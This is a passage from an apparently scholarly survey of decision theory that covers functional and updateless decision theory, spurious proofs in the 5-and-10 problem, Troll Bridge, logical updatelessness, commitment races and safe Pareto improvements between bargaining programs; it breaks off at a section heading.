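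Yudkowsky and Soares also attack CDT with a story about Death, who predicts perfectly where you will be tomorrow and will meet you there. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. An FDT agent stays and saves the money. A CDT agent treats Death's destination as fixed, so it has reason to flee whenever it expects to stay, and vice versa. Suppose it can buy, for $1, a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escaping. It declines because it calculates that its chance is already at least 50%, although it knows that without the coin it will certainly die. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues from such cases that both CDT and EDT face counterexamples that FDT avoids. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists deny that CDT gets these cases wrong. He adds that defenders of EDT, such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, have argued convincingly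 that medical cases like the smoking lesion would have to be highly unusual.

### What counts as a fair test

*New paper* (2017), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute that developed FDT, claims that FDT gains more utility than all earlier theories in every case that Levinstein and Soares consider. But anyone can invent a case in which a given theory loses. For example, a mind reader might pay $1,000,000 to whoever follows EDT, or punish whoever follows FDT. Claims of this kind therefore need some restriction on which problems count.

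Arbital's *Logical decision theories* calls a problem fair if only the results matter and not how the agent arrives at them. Yudkowsky and Soares require that the agent's beliefs are accurate and that the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, yet an FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win. They think this is intuitively unfair, and that one should compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result when the copy is of the CDT agent. They don't know how to translate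 problems in this way in general.

Schwarz objects that the definition assumes what it is meant to show, because FDT comes out ahead only if "depends" is read in a way that suits FDT. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the result also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent can't affect.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that decision theorists keep calling one theory better than another without defining "better". He proposes to measure a theory by the utility that would result from enforcing it on a whole population, for instance through education. He also proposes a new rule, personal decision theory, under which agents maximise the utility that, according to their own model, they themselves would get if an outside intervention set their act.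 He proves that this rule is optimal by his measure under certain assumptions.

It makes a large difference whether one enforces a theory on everybody or compares individuals who follow different theories. Wei Dai gives an example with a population of UDT agents that includes a small share ε of CDT agents. Nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. With the standard payoffs, if the UDT agents cooperate, the averages are

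UDT agent: 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε

CDT agent: 3(1 − ε) + 0 = 3 − 3ε

Each CDT agent gets exactly 1 more than each UDT agent, whatever ε is. At ε = 0.1, the averages are 2.7 and 1.7. The UDT agents still aren't making a mistake by their own standard. They all choose the same way, so if one of them defected, they all would, and each would get 0, which is worse than cooperating as long as ε is below 2/3.

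If the whole population followed UDT, everyone would get 2, and if it all followed CDT, everyone would get 0. UDT therefore does better when whole populations are compared, even though CDT agents do better than UDT agents within the mixed population. The case also weakens the argument that CDT agents would want to stop following CDT. They would want to in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver responds to the change, but here nobody can see the change, and a CDT agent that switched would lose 1 per game.

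Dai treats this as an open puzzle and asks on what basis one can then call UDT a clear advance. Another forum member replied that the problem isn't serious. On this view, the CDT agents benefit because the others mistake them for agents whose choices are linked to their own, much as someone can benefit from being the only person able to get away with cheating. By contrast, a few UDT agents among many CDT agents would defect too, and everyone would get 0.

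Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had FDT agents compete directly with CDT and EDT agents. If the agents in Dai's population multiplied according to their payoffs, the CDT agents would spread until they made up two thirds of it. At that point the UDT agents would no longer gain from cooperating.

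## What would follow if the program returned something else

Under UDT and FDT, an agent compares what would happen if its program returned each of its possible outputs. But a deterministic program returns only one output for a given input, and which one is a mathematical fact. If the program returns "cooperate", the claim that it returns "defect" is as false as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. In ordinary logic, a false claim implies every claim. "If the program returns 'defect', I get 3" and "if the program returns 'defect', I get a million" are therefore both true, so neither helps the agent choose.

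A logical counterfactual states what would be true if a program returned an output that it does not return. Similar statements about mathematics can seem sensible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) gives an example about encryption, which relies on the unproved belief that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. If that belief were false, the internet's encryption would fail, and this claim would still seem right after someone had proved the belief true. But formal logic gives no reason to prefer this consequence to any other.

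FDT avoids the difficulty by taking as given a graph of what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer an operation that makes a logical sentence true and adjusts everything else to match, but they don't know how to define one. They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would then have to imagine the predictor treating its actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

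### Choosing by proof

Proof-based UDT replaces the graph with a search for proofs. It treats the world as a program that contains the agent's program and returns an outcome. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the acts and checks whether PA proves "if the agent returns this act, the world returns this outcome". It chooses the first act that passes, or a default act if none does.

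Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its exact copy. The standard payoffs, from best to worst, are 3, 2, 0 and −1. The two copies always act alike, so neither act provably yields 3. Cooperating provably yields 2, so the agent cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where its copies are in the world, because any proof about the outcome accounts for them.

Like FairBot, this procedure can't run on a real computer, and Soares and Fallenstein offer it only as a definition of the best choice. The definition is also incomplete, because the procedure returns only the default when the outcome depends on chance or on facts that PA cannot prove.

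The order of the search protects the agent from false conditions. If PA proved that the agent does not return some act, it would also prove that returning this act leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false condition. The agent would then return either that act, in which case PA would have proved something false, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. As long as PA is sound, the agent gets the best outcome it can prove.

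This protection disappears when the procedure evaluates a different program. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. PA proves that the program doesn't return Medium, so it also proves that if the program returned Medium, the result would be worth 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) wonder what it means to ask what would happen if this program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

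### Taking $5 instead of $10

A more practical agent has to stop searching at some point, and this can lead it to make an absurd choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it gets. The world simply pays whatever the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

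(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect it to find no such proof. But let S be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

The following argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S:

1. Suppose S is provable, and the search is long enough to find the proof.
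2. The agent then takes the $5, so A = 5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A = 10 is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if S is provable, S is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The proof is valid and S is true, but "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent's choice makes the statement true.

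The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent built to look for one particular statement isn't really trying to maximise utility. Demski and Garrabrant concede that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what the two acts yield and choose the act with the higher payoff.

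But the problem doesn't depend on that default. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) describes an agent that checks a proof from another program and acts on it if it is valid. The other program searches for a proof of a statement much like S, and by the same argument it finds one. The proof is valid, so the agent takes the worse act even though it checked the proof for errors.

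### Three repairs

One repair is to look for short proofs first. This works for the even-handed agent in the simple world above, where short proofs show that each act yields its face value. But Slepnev points out that if the world runs a long calculation before it pays the $10, a spurious proof may be much shorter than a valid proof of the true payoff, because it can ignore the calculation. If the calculation ended with a payment of $0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice by accident.

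Limiting the proof search is no more reliable. With a low enough limit, Demski and Garrabrant's agent finds no proof and takes the $10 by default, which happens to be the better act. For the even-handed agent, a limit could exclude the genuine proof and leave the spurious one.

The most successful repair is the "chicken rule", under which the agent immediately takes any act it proves it won't take. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore never applies the rule, but the rule still blocks line 2 of the argument, because a proof that the agent takes the $5 would also prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10.

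Benson-Tilsen shows in *UDT with Known Search Order* that when an agent in a predictable world searches for proofs in a simple order, and knows that order, this rule is the only way to guarantee that the agent makes the best choice.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Many decisions are too complicated for an agent to prove what each act would yield. The agent could instead follow EDT and condition on the program returning each act, but the conditional probabilities are undefined for any act that the agent is certain it won't take.

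If an agent is slightly uncertain about its own choice, it can calculate what to expect from each act, but the answer may still not be sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best act only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that act, the agent is damaged and should pay a lot to have itself reset, so the act looks bad. The agent needs to know what the act would lead to, but the estimate reflects what might cause the agent to take it.

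The same thing can happen with a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit it. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where simple programs trade, and traders that bet well grow richer. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that repeatedly faces the 5-and-10 problem and each time takes the action with the higher conditional expectation.

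Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. These bets set the market's conditional expectations, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's first bet is accurate, and its second is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing, so it can do the same in every later round.

One commenter replies to Garrabrant that an inductor can avoid this trap if it gives probability 1 to everything already proved. But Garrabrant wants a method for cases where the agent can't prove what its acts yield. Another commenter suggests forcing the market to give every act at least a small probability. The trader still wouldn't lose money, because its bet on the $10 is settled only if the agent takes the $10.

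### What exploration teaches

Garrabrant therefore considers an agent that explores by picking an act at random with a small probability ε. The bad trader now loses money whenever the agent happens to take the $10, and the agent learns to take it in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the others.

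Exploration is dangerous if some of the acts are disastrous. It can also mislead an agent whose acts are being predicted. Suppose the agent gets the amount it takes, plus $100 times the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the $5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Exploration makes the agent take its less common act in 1% of rounds.

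| Usual act | Predicted chance of taking $5 | Payoff if it takes $5 | Payoff if it takes $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take $5** | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| **Take $10** | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

In each row, taking the $10 pays $5 more, so the agent learns to take it and ends up with about $11 per round. It would have got about $104 per round by usually taking the $5. Exploration shows the agent what happens when it unpredictably departs from its habit, but not what would happen if it had a different habit.

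In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same process destroys cooperation between an exploring agent and an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, a random defection earns the agent 3 instead of 2, because the opponent didn't predict it. The agent learns to defect, the opponent comes to expect this, and both end up near 0. A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would remove this problem, because it would respond to random acts too.

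Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose employer can read the guard's source code. The employer may be unable to predict a random theft, or may forgive it as an anomaly, so stealing looks profitable whenever the guard tries it as random exploration. But the employer would never hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that the chicken rule and exploration don't solve. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take another route for 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

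In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, in a way that avoids the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if PA also proved that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for an act that I really take, so PA is inconsistent.
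4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent stays off the bridge. This is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But Demski is troubled that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

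An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better. If it assigned probability p to the explosion, crossing would be worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below one half. In the second version, the agent uses conditional expectations and a chicken rule that makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

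Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the bridge blows up. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent refuses to cross no matter how unlikely it thinks the rule is to apply, and would still refuse if the explosion lowered its payoff by only a millionth of a unit.

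The argument extends to agents that explore at random, if the troll also punishes crossings made while exploring. It requires only that the agent accept the proofs it finds, not that it be logically omniscient. According to the post, an exploring agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Demski leaves out the derivation for this case, so the claim is less secure than the others.

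A learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs can avoid this problem. If it starts out expecting the crossing to go well, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. It may never learn to cross if it starts out pessimistic and the troll punishes every exploratory attempt, but then it is only responding to its experience.

One commenter thinks the first agent's reasoning is sane. The commenter argues that if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and hence that its own logic was consistent, but only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski replies that a chess player considering a move should not reason that only a fool would make it and that a fool would go on to lose. The move may look foolish only because the player has already rejected it. This reply is more convincing for the second agent, which doesn't need a proof of safety before it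 takes a risk.

The chicken rule thus prevents one kind of bad proof but makes another possible. Dropping it would bring back the spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common. Defining logical counterfactuals by the length of proofs also fails. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the original version of the problem, which he devised to refute a proposal of that kind.

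### Whether the question has an answer

Yudkowsky and Soares think that logical counterfactuals need a theory of their own, and that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's output were different. The comparison is imperfect, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, while the 5-and-10 problem arises from what an agent can prove about itself. The case for a separate theory rests mainly on the failure of the alternatives. Spurious proofs show that provable implication isn't enough, and Troll Bridge suggests that conditional probability isn't either.

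Some functional decision theorists still hope that conditional probability will be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that conditions on the output of the decision function, but it needs probabilities conditional on false logical sentences, which nobody has defined. Exploration works in the 5-and-10 problem, which supports this approach, but its failure against an equally well-informed predictor is evidence against the approach.

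Demski (2021) explores a looser view in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. On this view, counterfactuals, like probabilities, have to satisfy a few rules of coherence, but people can reasonably disagree within those rules, so it was a mistake to search for one correct procedure. An agent could then prove that crossing the bridge implies an explosion without having to expect an explosion when it considers crossing, which blocks the Troll Bridge argument. The remaining task is to find rules that exclude foolish counterfactuals, such as the belief that taking the $10 yields nothing.

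The question may also be badly posed. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that it means anything to ask which laws of logic would fail if a program returned a different output, and their program that always returns Low illustrates the doubt. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the answers look obvious only from outside. Someone describing a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can substitute a different agent to see what happens, but the agent itself can't view the problem from outside.

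They don't think this resolves the problem, because people manage to choose the $10. Someone who is sure they will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but these ideas do no harm as long as the $5 still looks worse. A formal agent can have equally absurd ideas about the $10, take the $5 because of them, and never discover its mistake.

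## Committing before the reasoning is done

Working out consequences takes time, and an agent can do better by committing to a policy before it has finished. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent pays after tails because it still plans as if the coin could have landed heads. A variant replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been even.

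Before you calculate the digit, a probability of ½ for each case seems reasonable, so being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. Suppose you then find that the digit is even. An odd digit is now a contradiction, whereas the coin could have landed the other way. To justify still paying, you need a prior that leaves open some mathematical facts you have since worked out. Planning from such a prior is known as logical updatelessness, and it raises the question of how much mathematics the prior should leave open.

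*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) argues for paying by imagining a weak agent that has to write a more powerful one. The weak agent will want its successor to pay, even if the digit is as obvious to the successor as 1 = 1, because for the weak agent the choice is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The post suggests that the successor should inherit a "logical prior" from its creator.

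The successor can still calculate the digit when that is useful. If someone offers it an even bet of $100 on the digit, it should calculate the digit and bet on the right side. Even judged from the ignorant prior, this policy is worth $100, while guessing is worth nothing on average. An updateless agent can gather information, but it decides in advance which of its choices should depend on what it finds out.

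But it is hard to say how ignorant the prior should be. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether you would still pay if the predictor replaced the digit of π with the 10,000th positive integer, or with 0. A sufficiently ignorant agent might give even odds on whether 0 is even, but few people would still want to pay on that basis.

The problem may not be well defined. When the digit is odd, the predictor has to know what you would have done if it had been even and you had checked it. With a coin, the predictor can show "tails" to a copy of you and see what it does. But a copy that calculates the digit correctly will find that it is odd, so the predictor must either deceive the copy or ask for its decision before it calculates.

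*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* considers a similar choice for parties who want to build an AI that serves both their goals. They could agree now on how much weight each goal gets, but the weights will probably look wrong once the parties know the relevant mathematical facts. They could instead bargain as if they knew even less than they do, or wait and let the AI set the weights, which a party has a reason to do if it expects the facts to favour it.

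### When more computing power loses money

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has far less computing power than the agent. It can't simulate the agent, but it knows the agent's decision rule and knows that the agent can simulate it. It can then reason as follows:

1. The agent will simulate me and find out whether I put the million in the opaque box.
2. It will then treat the contents as a fixed fact, and take both boxes for the extra $1,000.
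3. I should therefore leave the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A UDT agent too slow to run the simulation would have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

The agent can avoid this problem by refusing to run the simulation, as long as the predictor can foresee the refusal. But the agent has to refuse before it knows what the predictor did, and perhaps before it has thought much about the predictor, since ordinary reflection could also reveal the prediction.

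*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a related game that Slepnev described in 2011. A human plays against a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who understands the situation can write 9. The agent simulates the human, finds the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. If the agent had settled on 5 without running the simulation, and the human had known this, the human's best choice would have been 5 too.

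One repair is for the agent to choose a policy using a short, early computation and make its longer computations follow that policy. The agent could choose to take one box this way, and what it later learned about the predictor would make no difference. It is hard to decide when to stop the early computation. If the agent stops it too soon, it may choose a foolish policy, and if the agent lets it run too long, it may learn what the predictor did before choosing.

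### What to learn and what to ignore

In both games, the agent bases its choice on something it calculated, and it does badly because the other player exploits this. Ignoring the calculation would protect the agent, but in most other situations it needs the result.

Any agent has to choose, from some early state of knowledge, what its later acts will depend on. It can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because if that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit it as before, and if it doesn't, the agent has made the decision in ignorance. Agents with different early beliefs will choose differently, and there is no obvious rule that they would all accept.

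Those early beliefs may also be poor. Suppose an updateless agent's prior assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to a world whose rulers will pay it $1 billion if its policy is to refuse all counterfactual muggings. This adds $1,000,000 to the expected value of refusing, far more than the $4,950 expected from paying. So the agent will refuse in our world too, even after seeing overwhelming evidence that it isn't in the other one.

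An agent can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because the same digit of π is even, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the digit had been odd. If the prior justifies paying once, it also justifies paying every week. After two years the agent has paid more than $10,000 for the sake of a case it knows is impossible.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong wiki entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, says that UDT works well when its prior gives the actual problem a high probability, but in some senses doesn't learn. Open-minded updatelessness lets the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. In one version, the agent plans from the beliefs it held some time ago and gradually updates them on every fact it learns. This agent would pay the weekly predictor for a while and eventually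 stop.

Even a defender of UDT has a reason to allow some learning of this kind. Suppose designers want an AI to plan from humans' actual prior but can't tell which of two candidates it is. They would want the AI to find out instead of planning forever from an even mixture of the two. The usual objection is that an agent may want to prevent its own future updates because, by its present beliefs, they will cost it money.

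Another compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. In a counterfactual mugging, an agent following this rule pays when the predictor tosses a coin but refuses when the predictor uses a digit the agent has calculated. The agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it gives up the gains from muggings based on mathematical facts, and opponents can still exploit what it works out about them.

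*Open-Minded Updatelessness* also lists Geometric UDT, a variant that Demski published in November 2025. It divides the possible worlds into groups and looks for a policy that is a reasonable bargain between them. With a single group it is ordinary UDT, and with small enough groups the agent updates fully. If the odd and even cases form separate groups, the even case only loses from a single mugging and has no reason to agree. But if the same digit also decides a second mugging with the roles reversed, paying in both gives each case

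10,000 − 100 = $9,900

so both have a reason to agree. The result depends on how someone divides the worlds into groups, just as the result in ordinary UDT depends on the prior.

### Whether an agent would keep its decision rule

UDT's supporters have long argued that a UDT agent has no reason to replace its decision rule, unlike a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs of this claim, the first they know of. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

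The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces, including any behaviour the agent brings about by modifying itself. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. By assumption, the two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

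Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent never has to trust a later decision. It makes every decision in a single calculation, which no realistic agent could do. They want an agent to be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do.

They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses each act separately while uncertain about the others. The second theorem also assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its acts, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's own act. This excludes cases where the agent can do better only by changing several acts together. Under both assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. But Demski and colleagues call the new assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They also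 explore narrower assumptions, such as allowing each modification to change only one response.

Both theorems use the agent's original prior to judge every policy, so they don't show that the prior is worth keeping. Whether it is worth keeping is the main doubt about UDT. The theorems also don't clearly apply to the agent that can simulate its predictor. That predictor responds to how much computing power the agent has, so two agents that would behave alike might receive different payoffs.

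### Commitment races

The danger grows when several agents try to settle their policies early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. An agent that commits early can therefore control what the others do later, so each has a reason to commit before considering what the others will do.

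How early an agent commits depends on which of the others' commitments it has learned about by then, not on clock time. It might learn of them by reading code, running a simulation, or just thinking about the other agent's incentives.

Slepnev's game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each player submits a program, and both authors are choosing between two. One program always demands 6 out of 10. The other reads its opponent's code, takes what is left if the opponent makes a fixed demand, and otherwise demands 5. The payoffs are:

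| | Other always demands 6 | Other responds |
|---|---|---|
| **Always demand 6** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| **Respond** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

Let q be the probability that the other author has submitted the fixed demand. Demanding 6 is worth 6(1 − q), and responding is worth 4q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − q. The fixed demand is better if q is below 1/5. If both authors think q is 0.1, each expects 5.4 from demanding 6 and 4.9 from responding. Both submit the fixed demand, their demands total 12, and both get nothing.

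Investigating the other author first could have prevented this, but an author who does so risks finding that the other has already committed to 6, and can then do no better than take 4. An author might instead commit without looking, hoping to get 6.

Early commitments can lead to conflict even when the players aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. They use different formulas for a fair division, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into a war. The same conflict can arise in the division of 10 if each player sincerely believes that its fair share is 6.

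### Why reading the code does not decide who yields

The players choose their programs before the programs read each other's code. A program that always demands 6 still demands 6 even if it reads that its opponent does the same.

A more flexible program could demand 6 and fall back to 4 if it sees that its opponent won't lower its demand. This avoids a clash with an opponent that always demands 6, but it also rewards that opponent. An author who expects to meet the flexible program will therefore submit the fixed demand, and if both authors expect to meet it, both will do so and their programs will clash. A program that never falls back can't be exploited in this way, but it clashes with any other program that makes the same fixed demand.

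The folk theorem doesn't help either, because it allows many divisions as equilibria without selecting one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) therefore doesn't assume that the players reach an equilibrium. Each player submits the program that is best according to their own beliefs about the other, and these beliefs may be wrong. In the paper's example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each player. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0.

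Suppose player 1 expects player 2's program to choose slot 2 unless it faces the program "always slot 1", in which case it will choose slot 1. Player 1 then does best to submit "always slot 1". If player 2 has the corresponding belief about player 1's program and submits "always slot 2", the meeting doesn't take place and both get nothing.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' programs that leaves nobody worse off, whatever programs they started with, and makes somebody better off in at least one case. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the idea for players who instruct delegates but can't assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate it with two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the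 territory equals its chance of winning the war.

For program games, DiGiovanni and colleagues construct these improvements with "renegotiation programs". Each contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that replaces some outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it.
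2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both players' rules replace that outcome with the same one, play one's own part of the new outcome.
4. Otherwise, play one's own part of the default outcome.

In the scheduling game, suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both rules replace any mismatch with slot 3. Each payoff rises from 0 to 1. If the defaults had agreed on a slot, the rules would have kept it.

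DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken a player's position if the players are certain that nobody will punish it. This means that whenever two programs don't renegotiate with each other, the opponent must treat a renegotiation program just as it would treat the default inside it, and the default must likewise ignore the opponent's ability to renegotiate. Adding renegotiation then changes nothing when the programs don't renegotiate, and when they do, it helps or makes no difference. The player therefore never expects to lose by adding it, and will add it if they break ties in favour of renegotiation.

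### Agreeing on the improvement

The two rules have to specify the same improvement. After a clash over slots, player 1 would rather switch to slot 1 and player 2 to slot 2. If each rule allows only the switch its own player prefers, both players still get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program names a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule chooses an outcome from the overlap that the players can't improve on without making one of them worse off. The players still have to use the same rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither has a reason to prefer one rule to another, since each can adjust their set to suit the rule. Agreeing on a rule would then be like agreeing on a programming language.

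Their guarantee is based on each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the scheduling game that payoff is 1 for both players, because the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and random mixtures of the two. After a clash, player 1 can safely accept any outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 could have got 1 by conceding slot 1, so this gives them no reason to bargain harder. Player 2 can do the same with the roles reversed, and the two sets of acceptable outcomes overlap where both players get 1.

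The offer has to depend on the opponent's program. If player 1's program always accepted a payoff of 1 each, the selection rule might choose that outcome against an opponent that would otherwise have agreed to something better for player 1.

The proof also assumes that players are not punished for using this kind of renegotiation. If a player adds the safe outcomes to their set, the opponent can respond only by adding safe outcomes too. Adding outcomes that are at least as good for both players must not lead the selection rule to choose something worse for either. The players must also be able to choose from a continuous range of outcomes, for example by randomising together. Under these conditions, each player is willing to use a program that secures at least the minimum if the other does the same.

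That minimum can be worthless. In the division of 10, one efficient outcome gives everything to the other player, so the minimum is 0, the same as each player gets when both demand 6. If the rules allowed only demands from 1 to 9, the minimum would be 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no stronger guarantee holds in general, because players with conflicting interests may hold beliefs that leave them at the minimum.

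### What renegotiation leaves open

Reducing the damage from a clash may encourage players to risk one. Suppose both players in the division of 10 know that if they both demand 6, their programs will renegotiate to 3 each. Demanding 6 is then worth 6(1 − q) + 3q = 6 − 3q, while responding is still worth 5 − q. Demanding 6 is therefore better whenever q is below 1/2, compared with 1/5 without renegotiation. At q = 0.3, demanding 6 is worth 5.1 with renegotiation and 4.2 without it, while responding is worth 4.7. Renegotiation improves on the programs' defaults in every clash, but players may choose more aggressive defaults because of it. An opponent who foresees this may refuse to renegotiate.

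Another proposal is a surrogate goal, something an agent starts to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what the agent originally valued. If the agent responds to both kinds of threat the same way, the threatener loses no bargaining power, and a threat that is carried out does less damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. The approach may work only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making other commitments, which would raise the question of timing again.

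It can also be hard to tell whether a safe improvement exists. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study this question for three kinds of commitment. They give efficient methods for some cases and show that others are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, adds that AI systems or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule out these improvements or remove the other side's reason to accept them. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI from ever changing its values, which would also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. The theory also assumes that programs can read each other exactly and recognise a renegotiation program.

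### Would capable agents avoid the race?

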